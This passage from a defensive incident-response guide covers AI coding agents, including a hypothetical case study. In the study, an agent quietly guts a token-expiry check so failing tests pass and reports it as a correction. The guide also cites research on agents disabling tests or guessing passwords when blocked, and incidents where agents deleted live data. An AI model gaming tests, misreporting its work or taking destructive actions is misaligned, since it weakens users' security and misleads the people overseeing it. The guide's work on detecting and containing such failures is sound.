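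If no answers are high, the flaw can go into the normal ticket queue. If one is high, the code owner deals with it that day. If two are high, the incident lead declares an incident and the team completes the first five steps that day. Three or four high answers justify calling people in at night and stopping all releases from the affected projects. Nobody has tested these cut-offs, so a company should try them on its own past incidents and adjust them.

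Snowflake's flaw would score at least three, because its token could read internal security reports, anyone with a GitHub account could steal the token, and a leak of those reports could not be undone. The Replit deletion would also have scored three on the first day, even if the database mattered only to one small team. The agent could change live data, nothing prevented a repeat, and the user believed the loss was permanent. The score would have fallen to two once the rollback worked.

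The severity scale leaves out the agent's intent. Amazon and the Financial Times still explain Kiro's deletion differently, but customers lost access to the same service either way. A team that lowered the severity because the agent "meant well" would also be relying on its weakest evidence. Intent is hard to establish early, because an agent's own account is unreliable and an attacker can make an intrusion look like an accident.

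### Where the order matters most

If a laptop may be running malware, responders should disconnect it from the network before copying its disk, so step 4 comes before that part of step 3. Meanwhile, a colleague can copy the logs and transcripts stored elsewhere. Credential revocation comes after isolation because of malware like the TanStack worm. Dehghantanha's containment checklist puts revocation first, which is reasonable for an agent in a disposable sandbox but risky for one on a developer's laptop.

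Responders have to copy files before deleting them. On the evening of the attack, TanStack deleted every cache in all its repositories, which stopped the tampered files from running again. In its post-mortem, TanStack still asked whether the attacker had tampered with a second set of cached files, and saved copies could have helped answer that. OSV advises users to delete the lockfile and reinstall, but the old lockfile may be the best record of which version a machine received, so responders should save it first.

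Responders should start containment before they know the cause. By its own timeline, Grafana Labs finished suspending its GitHub applications at 21:10 UTC on 16 May and identified the root cause almost 20 hours later. It was slower to start containment. The security team learned of the ransom claim at 08:30 but didn't confirm the compromise until 17:39. Pausing merges and releases during those nine hours would have been easy to undo if the claim had been false.

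TanStack took a similar step with much less information. About ten minutes after acknowledging the first report, a maintainer removed everyone else's right to push code, in case the attacker had reached their machines. In a company that uses coding agents, this would also stop any agent working under those accounts.

### Searching three ways

The search by dependency covers the package, everything that depends on it and any related packages. Responders should repeat it as information improves. The first outside report on TanStack listed 14 packages, and the maintainers found the full total of 42 about an hour later, after scanning all 295 of their packages. The search should also cover other registries. Pezo found that the PromptMink attackers had published a Python package on PyPI with similar malware, which a search of JavaScript lockfiles would miss.

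Responders can inspect a suspect package by downloading it with `npm pack` and opening the archive as ordinary files. OSV recommends this for the TanStack packages because it doesn't run their install scripts. A disposable machine is still the right place for this.

The search by time starts when an attacker could first have acted and ends when a test shows that the old credentials no longer work. The team checks that every release in that period has a matching source commit and pipeline run. According to OpenSourceMalware, the malicious durabletask versions uploaded in May had neither, so this check would have exposed them, but it would have missed TanStack's malicious packages, which came from inside a genuine run. The team therefore also has to compare the contents of each release with its source, as Cline did for its npm packages.

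The search for repeated errors covers other work by the same model, under the same instructions or on the same type of task. It can take longer than any other step and has no natural end, so the incident lead should set a limit before it begins. One reasonable limit is to review every change that shares at least two of those three features and to search the whole company's code for the exact name of the bad package or the exact code pattern. If the first 50 changes reviewed contain another instance of the error, the team widens the search.

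When repairing the project, an older version of a package is sometimes safer than the newest. OSV advised users to pin TanStack packages to versions from before the attack, which for most packages meant a release from 15 March. Pinning gives the team a known-good version until a clean new one is available, but the team has to check that the older release doesn't bring back a vulnerability.

### Conditions for returning an agent to service

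A repaired project doesn't justify giving the agent its old permissions back. Grafana Labs lifted its code freeze one repository at a time. Staff had to review each repository fully and move it to a system that issues short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. An agent should have to meet similar conditions:

1. The project and the agent's state have passed the test in step 8.
2. The agent has a new account or new credentials, with only the permissions its next task needs.
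3. Something outside the model now prevents the harmful action. This may be a database permission, a blocked package or a required review.
4. Somebody has stopped this particular agent in a drill since the incident, and its logs reached separate storage.
5. The agent has repeated the original task and several variations on a disposable copy, and the team has decided beforehand how many clean runs it needs.
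6. A named person has accepted the remaining risk in writing.

The third condition matters most because it doesn't depend on the model behaving well. A rule written by Xiao and colleagues' system can add another check, but it can't replace a permission, because the agent itself judges whether a plan breaks the rule.

For the fifth, Dehghantanha recommends changing the hidden test scenarios over time so that a team doesn't end up preparing its agents for one familiar test. If the cause remains unknown, no number of clean runs can show that the team has removed it. The team can still return the agent to service with permissions so narrow that a repeat would do little harm.

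The agent should return to service in stages. At first it only reads code and suggests changes. Then it may open pull requests, which people review and merge, and later it may install approved packages. Production access comes last, if the agent needs it. If the agent does something unexplained, it goes back a stage.

Some agents shouldn't return to service after an incident. Rizwan reports that Cline removed its issue-sorting workflow and will give any replacement read-only access and no shell. That is sensible when people can do the task by hand and strangers can write the text the agent reads.

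### The review

The review should measure containment time from the first warning. Counting from Khan's public post would put Cline's containment time at 30 minutes and leave out the 39 days in which nobody acted on his private reports.

A useful review also records what went right by luck. TanStack's post-mortem notes that the malware broke the project's tests, which made the attack easier to notice, and that a more careful attacker might have published unnoticed for hours longer. The team can't count on such luck again, so it needs an alert on its own releases. Each open question needs an owner, or the team may never answer it.

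### Whether stopping the agents stops development

Agents now draft so much code that pausing all of them could cut a large part of a company's development work. Stopping shared systems can also hurt outsiders, as it did when GitHub disabled Microsoft's repositories. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*, 49 of those repositories belonged to the Azure organisation.

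This objection justifies limiting the pause, but not skipping it. Responders should stop every agent that shares the suspect account, software, instructions or package. The rest can keep working as long as they don't install packages, merge code or use production credentials. Dehghantanha suggests a mode in which a suspect agent describes the actions it would take without carrying them out, though this is no use if the agent's software may be malicious.

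If responders don't yet know what the agents share, they should stop all of them and review the decision every hour. A two-hour full stop is much less disruptive than Grafana's eight-day freeze of non-critical changes. The inventory shortens the pause because it shows which agents use a given file or account. Without one, a company may have to keep all its agents stopped while somebody works this out.

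Urgent security fixes need an exception. A person can write and merge them, or a newly built agent can draft them on a clean machine with no access to the suspect files.

### A version for small teams

A team of three can't assign a separate owner to each of eleven steps, and some of the responses above were very large. Grafana Labs carried out 1,500 security reviews of pull requests, and another 2,300 reviews for unauthorised changes in one critical repository.

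Small teams have less to search, though, and can often rebuild a system instead of investigating it. Wiping a laptop takes an afternoon, while proving it is clean may take a specialist several days. TanStack's few maintainers deleted their caches, merged a first set of workflow fixes and published an advisory within about 90 minutes of acknowledging the report. They had help from outside researchers, who had already identified the malicious code.

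A minimum version has eight steps:

1. **Write down the time and stop the agents.** Pause their scheduled jobs too, and block merges and releases.
2. **Disconnect suspect machines.** Leave them switched on, and ask colleagues not to revoke anything yet.
3. **Save the evidence.** Copy the transcripts, lockfiles, logs and affected branches to storage that the agents can't reach.
4. **Revoke the credentials from a clean machine.** Include every token, key and app authorisation that the agent or machine could use, and test that the old ones fail.
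5. **Warn the people who need to know.** Check the legal deadlines on the first day, and report a malicious package to its registry immediately.
6. **Search for other copies.** Look for the bad package, code or instruction on every branch and machine.
7. **Repair the code and rebuild everything suspect.** Wipe exposed machines, and start the agent again with new settings and an empty memory.
8. **Return the agent with fewer permissions.** Write one page on what happened, and add a test or a block that would have prevented it.

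For a vulnerability that nobody has exploited, the team can skip the second step and usually the fourth. For a malicious package, the team should complete the first two steps within minutes, before anyone discusses the cause.

The short version skips most of the investigation into why the agent acted. A small team may never learn whether a README or the model's own error led to a bad package, so it should keep the agent's permissions narrow for longer. Before an incident, the team still needs at least a list of its credentials, transcripts stored away from the laptops, and a working way to stop its agents. One person can set these up in a day or two, and a company that can't spare the time should keep its agents away from production systems and publishing credentials.

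## A worked example: an agent weakens a login check

There is less public evidence for the runbook's column on weakened protections than for the other two, so this section tests it on an invented incident. Suppose the online shop now has 22 code repositories and a coding agent whose changes merge automatically once the tests pass. Early one Monday, the shop's login tests start failing, and a developer tells the agent to fix them. The agent's change goes live at 09:00, and from then on the shop accepts expired session tokens.

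At 08:00 on Thursday, another developer picks up a test phone that nobody has used since the previous week. It is still logged in, although sessions should end after 12 hours without use. By then, the exposure window has been open for 71 hours, and it stays open until somebody restores the check.

### How the check disappeared

A session token is a piece of text that a browser or app sends with each request to show that the customer has already logged in. The shop's tokens contain the customer's number, an identifier, the time of issue, an expiry time and a signature. The service makes the signature with a secret signing key, so nobody without the key can forge a token. *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, 2015), the standard for this kind of token, forbids services to accept a token after its expiry time, with a few minutes' leeway for differences between clocks. This limits how long a thief can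 use a token taken from a lost phone, for example.

Before Monday, the check worked like this:

```
claims = decode(token, signing_key)   # fails if the signature is wrong
if now() >= claims.expires_at:
    reject("session expired")
allow(claims.customer)
```

The agent changed one line:

```
claims = decode(token, signing_key)
if claims.expires_at is missing:
    reject("session expired")
allow(claims.customer)
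```

The new line checks only that a token has an expiry time. Every token the shop issues has one, so the check never rejects any of them. Someone skimming the change could miss this because the line still includes the expiry time. Strangers still can't forge tokens, but anyone who has copied a real one can use it long after it should have expired.

The fault was in the test data. A sample token saved in the test files a year earlier had expired on Sunday night. Joyner, McCune and colleagues warn in *Design for Recovery*, a chapter of a Google book, that a fixed date in code may be a "time bomb". The right repair was to make the tests create a new token on each run. The agent's change also made every test pass, because the tests sent only tokens that the service was supposed to accept, and none that it should refuse.

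Experiments have found the same gap. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) describes agents that wrote network programs, which the researchers then attacked. Three programs by the model Kimi 2.6 passed every public test, yet 22 of the 25 attacks with a clear result succeeded. When the model also had the full security specification, only 2 of 27 succeeded. Tests can also penalise safer code. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) found that some stricter programs failed a benchmark because they rejected the short secret or the password "pass1" used in its tests.

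### Thursday, hour by hour

| Time | Who | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 08:05 | Incident lead | Records a weakened protection, with the agent's role unknown, and declares an incident |
| 08:10 | Platform engineer | Pauses the agent and its scheduled runs, and blocks merges and releases |
| 08:15 | Security analyst | Starts copying the session transcript, Monday's branch and test results, the agent configuration file and the login records |
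| 08:25 | Code owner | Reverts the agent's change |
| 08:40 | Security analyst | Sends an expired token to the live service, which rejects it |
| 09:00 | Code owner | Searches all 22 repositories for the faulty line, finds it in two more services and reverts both changes |
| 09:30 | Security analyst | Searches the login records for expired tokens that the service accepted |
| 11:00 | Platform engineer | Ends the affected customers' sessions |
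| 13:00 | Code owner and a colleague | Finish reading the agent's other login changes and find the error in a third service |
| 14:00 | Legal lead | Starts the reporting deadlines, after two customers deny making logins in the records |

The severity is high on all four of the runbook's questions. The tokens give access to customers' accounts, the flaw affects every customer, and a leak of their data would be irreversible. At 08:05 nobody knows how easily an attacker could get old tokens, so that question counts as high too.

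The team leaves laptops connected because nothing so far points to malicious code. The incident lead also keeps logins on, because switching them off would close the shop to most customers and a revert takes only 15 minutes. *Lessons Learned from Two Decades of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, advises matching the risk of a countermeasure to the severity of the problem. The lesson comes from a YouTube outage in which a risky attempt to reduce the load caused further failures.

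The analyst reads the transcript at about 10:00, when the service has been safe for over an hour. It shows that the agent saw the error "session expired", replaced the comparison, ran the tests and reported that it had "corrected expiry handling". The agent had read no text from outside the company, so the likely cause is its own mistake.

### Reverting before repairing

Restoring the missing comparison by hand would take five minutes, and some developers would prefer that to a revert. *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) describes Google's opposite habit of rolling back to the old version first and investigating afterwards. People make mistakes when they write a fix under pressure, and Google has often seen a hasty fix fail or make the problem worse.

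Handing the fix to an agent carries a similar risk. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 170 cases in which an agent's code passed the available checks but was still insecure. The agent had introduced a new vulnerability in 30.6 per cent of them. The study used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, so the rate is weak evidence about current agents, but the problem persists. In one case from *SecProbe*, an agent repaired the session checks on a settings page but left a faulty check in place that was meant to stop anyone from reusing a one-time code.

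The revert brings back the failing tests, and the shop's pipeline blocks any release while a test fails. The incident lead allows one exception, after the code owner confirms that every failing test uses the expired sample token. Switching off all the tests would have been quicker, but it could have let another fault through.

The code owner also has to choose how much to revert. Restoring the previous Friday's version of the whole service would remove two later changes, one of which fixed a security flaw. Joyner and colleagues warn about this kind of rollback. The code owner therefore reverts only the agent's commit.

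A new fix is better if the old version has the same flaw or later work depends on the agent's change. A new fix may also be necessary if the release changed the database because, as Hilton points out, the old program may not work with the new layout. The team should then switch off the affected feature while one person writes the fix and another reviews it.

### Searching the login records

For each request, the shop's login records contain the time, the token's identifier and expiry time, the device and the network address. The analyst selects every accepted request between 09:00 on Monday and 08:40 on Thursday that arrived more than five minutes after its token expired. If the records lacked the expiry time, the analyst could calculate it by using the identifier to look up when the service issued the token and adding 12 hours.

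The search finds 1,840 customers. Most of them had probably just opened the shop on their own phones and noticed nothing. The analyst narrows the list to the 11 customers whose tokens arrived from a device or network they had not used before. The shop contacts them, and two say the logins were not theirs. The other 1,829 could still have been affected, because malware on a customer's own computer would use the familiar device and network.

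The shop's phone app uses the same login service, so the two denials probably start the deadlines under the Cyber Resilience Act as well as the GDPR. The first warning is due at 14:00 on Friday.

Restoring the check did not end every bad session. The service gives active customers a new token before the old one expires, so they don't have to log in while shopping. Between Monday and Thursday, it also gave new tokens to people using expired ones, and those new tokens pass the restored check. A real product, the development platform Coder, had a similar weakness. According to OSV's *GHSA-3rw9-wmc8-8948*, Coder sometimes ignored the expiry of the token behind a login. It renewed its own session keys when they were used, so a key used every day never expired.

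A team can delete sessions it distrusts if the server stores them, which is the most common arrangement according to MDN's *Session management*. The shop's tokens carry all their own information, and the service checks them without a database lookup, so there is no session to delete. But the shop already has a feature for lost phones that rejects all of one customer's tokens issued before a given time. The platform engineer applies it to all 1,840 customers, who then have to log in again, as they would have earlier in the week if the check had worked.

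### When to replace the signing key

Replacing the signing key invalidates every token at once, including those of customers whose sessions are fine. It is justified if somebody may have copied the key, because a thief could use it to make tokens for any customer with any expiry time. It is also justified if the team can't tell which sessions to end, or has no tested way to end them separately. Adding a way to do that during the incident would mean another rushed change to the login code.

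None of this applies to the main shop, so the team keeps its key. The third service with the error is the staff site, which has its own key. The agent's change went live there 19 days ago, but the site's login records go back only 14 days. An intruder could have used an expired token in the first five days and kept renewing the session ever since, and nobody could find that session. So the team replaces the staff key, and 30 employees have to log in again.

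Doing the same to customers would be far more disruptive. If 40,000 are logged in and one in fifty has forgotten the password, the shop can expect about 800 password resets. Walcer and colleagues report that when Google accidentally logged users out on a much larger scale in February 2017, manual account recovery claims rose tenfold and full recovery took about 12 hours. Google's teams had also planned to manage the incident over Hangouts and Meet, which depended on the same logins. A company should agree on a communication channel that will still work after the logout before it replaces its key.

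In a routine key replacement, a service may accept both the old and new keys for a while so that users aren't interrupted. The staff site can't do that here, because accepting the old key would keep the suspect sessions valid.

### The agent's other 140 changes

In the 30 days before the discovery, the shop merged 140 other pull requests by the same agent across its 22 repositories. The agent made 60 of them under the configuration file it used on Monday, which includes the line "do not finish until every test passes". Nine of those 60 touched login code, and three of the nine contain the same error. At 15 minutes each, reading all 140 takes 35 hours, so the team starts where the error is most likely:

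| Stage | Reading time | Result | What stays uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search every repository for the faulty line | A few minutes | Two of the three errors | Whether the agent wrote the same error in other words |
| Read the 9 login changes made under the same instructions | 2¼ hours | The third error, worded differently | Whether the agent weakened anything outside the login code |
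| Read the other 51 changes made under those instructions | 12¾ hours | No more copies | Whether the agent makes this error under other instructions |
| Read the remaining 80, beginning with login, permission and workflow files | 20 hours | No more copies | Errors that the reviewers missed, and anything older than 30 days |

If the nine login changes had been clean, the runbook's limit would have let the team stop earlier and skip those of the 80 changes that did not touch login code. Finding three errors in the first nine changes is a reason to read every change, but it is a poor basis for predicting the total number of errors, because the team chose those nine as the most likely to be wrong.

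Reviewers will probably find some unrelated bugs. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed agents' merged pull requests in popular open-source projects in 2025 and found that 4.5 per cent needed a confirmed fix within 30 days. At that rate, about six of the shop's 140 pull requests would need one, so a handful of unrelated bugs would not mean that the incident is spreading.

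The clean result in the third stage is also weak evidence about the instruction itself, because the error appeared only in login changes and the agent had few chances to repeat it in the other 51.

### A test that would have failed on Monday

The code owner first repairs the old tests so that they create their own tokens. The new regression test then checks both sides of the rule:

```
old = make_token(customer, expires_at = now() - 1 hour)
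new = make_token(customer, expires_at = now() + 1 hour)
assert service.rejects(old)
assert service.accepts(new)
```

Both tokens have correct signatures and belong to a real test account, so nothing else should cause the service to reject the first one. Without the second assertion, a broken service that rejected every token would pass the test.

Following the runbook, the team checks that the new test fails on Monday's version and passes on the restored one. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) requires the same of its security tests. It also rejects tests that only search the source code for certain words, because an agent could satisfy them by adding a comment. A failure on Monday's version counts only if the service accepted the expired token. *AuraForge* (2026) similarly never treats a missing package or a failed connection as evidence of a vulnerability.

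### Human review for critical files

The shop now requires a named person to approve any change to login code, permission rules, encryption or workflow files. The rule also covers the tests for that code, the agent's configuration file and the list of protected files, since an agent could otherwise weaken the protection by editing them. The reviewer must be someone who maintains the code and cannot be the developer who gave the agent its task.

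Such a rule would change how people work on many projects. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4 per cent of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. The extra reviewing seems manageable for the shop. If login changes are as common in the agent's other work as in the 60, there will be about 21 a month, or one each working day. Changes to the other protected files will add to that.

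A reviewer could still have missed Monday's change because the new line looked so much like the old one. The regression test covers that case, and a reviewer may catch other weakened protections that have no test.

### Whether the agent can return

The team replaces the line "do not finish until every test passes" with two instructions: the service must reject expired tokens, and the agent must stop and report any test that seems wrong. Written security requirements helped in one of Farinha's experiments, where 18 of 21 working programs resisted every attack with them, compared with 17 of 26 without. That experiment used only one model, and the requirements came from Farinha's own manual.

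The shop also gives the agent a tool for handing a problem to a person. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents repair tasks and blocked the repairs, for example by making the source files read-only. Some agents guessed passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Agents tried such workarounds after they had enough evidence to stop in 3.89 per cent of runs without a hand-over tool and 0.68 per cent with one. One model hardly ever used the tool, so the shop has to check that its own agent does.

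Asking the agent whether a service should reject expired tokens would not show whether the agent's code rejects them. *When Talk Isn't Code* compared models' answers about security with the programs they wrote. In 22 of the 26 cases where a model's programs lacked a particular security check, the model had named that check when asked.

The team instead repeats Monday's task 20 times on a disposable copy, with the expired sample token back in place. Each time, the agent repairs the test or asks for help. Clean reruns are weak evidence, so the incident lead relies mainly on the review rule. The agent returns the following Thursday. It can open pull requests in all 22 repositories, but it can no longer merge changes to protected files without a person's approval.

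### If the agent had also installed a malicious package

Now change one fact. At 08:30 on Thursday, the transcript shows that the agent installed a package for handling dates at 08:40 on Monday, and the package turns out to be malicious. Several steps move or grow:

| Step | Weakened check only | With the malicious package |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation | None | Immediately, for every machine that installed the package |
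| Exposure window | Starts at 09:00 on Monday, when the change goes live | Starts at 08:40, with the installation |
| Evidence | The transcript is good evidence | Logs from outside the laptop come first |
| Credentials | The team ends the affected sessions | The team also revokes everything those machines could use, after isolating them |
| Customer signing key | Stays | Replaced, if any of those machines could read it |
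| Login records | Search for expired tokens | Also search for tokens that the service never issued |
| Other work | Read the 140 changes | First trace the package on every branch and machine |
| Notices | Authorities and customers | Also the package registry, on the same day |
| Return to service | New instructions and the review rule | Also a rebuilt machine and new credentials |

The code owner can continue the revert from a clean machine while the analyst disconnects the laptop. If only one person is available, they should disconnect the laptop before continuing the revert.

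The signing key matters most here because a thief who has it can create a token that expires next year, which a search for expired tokens would miss. The analyst therefore compares the identifiers of all accepted tokens with the service's record of the identifiers it issued. An identifier missing from that record is strong evidence of forgery, but a thief could copy a real identifier into a forged token. If the malware could have reached the key, the team should replace the key even if the search finds nothing, and accept the 800 password resets.
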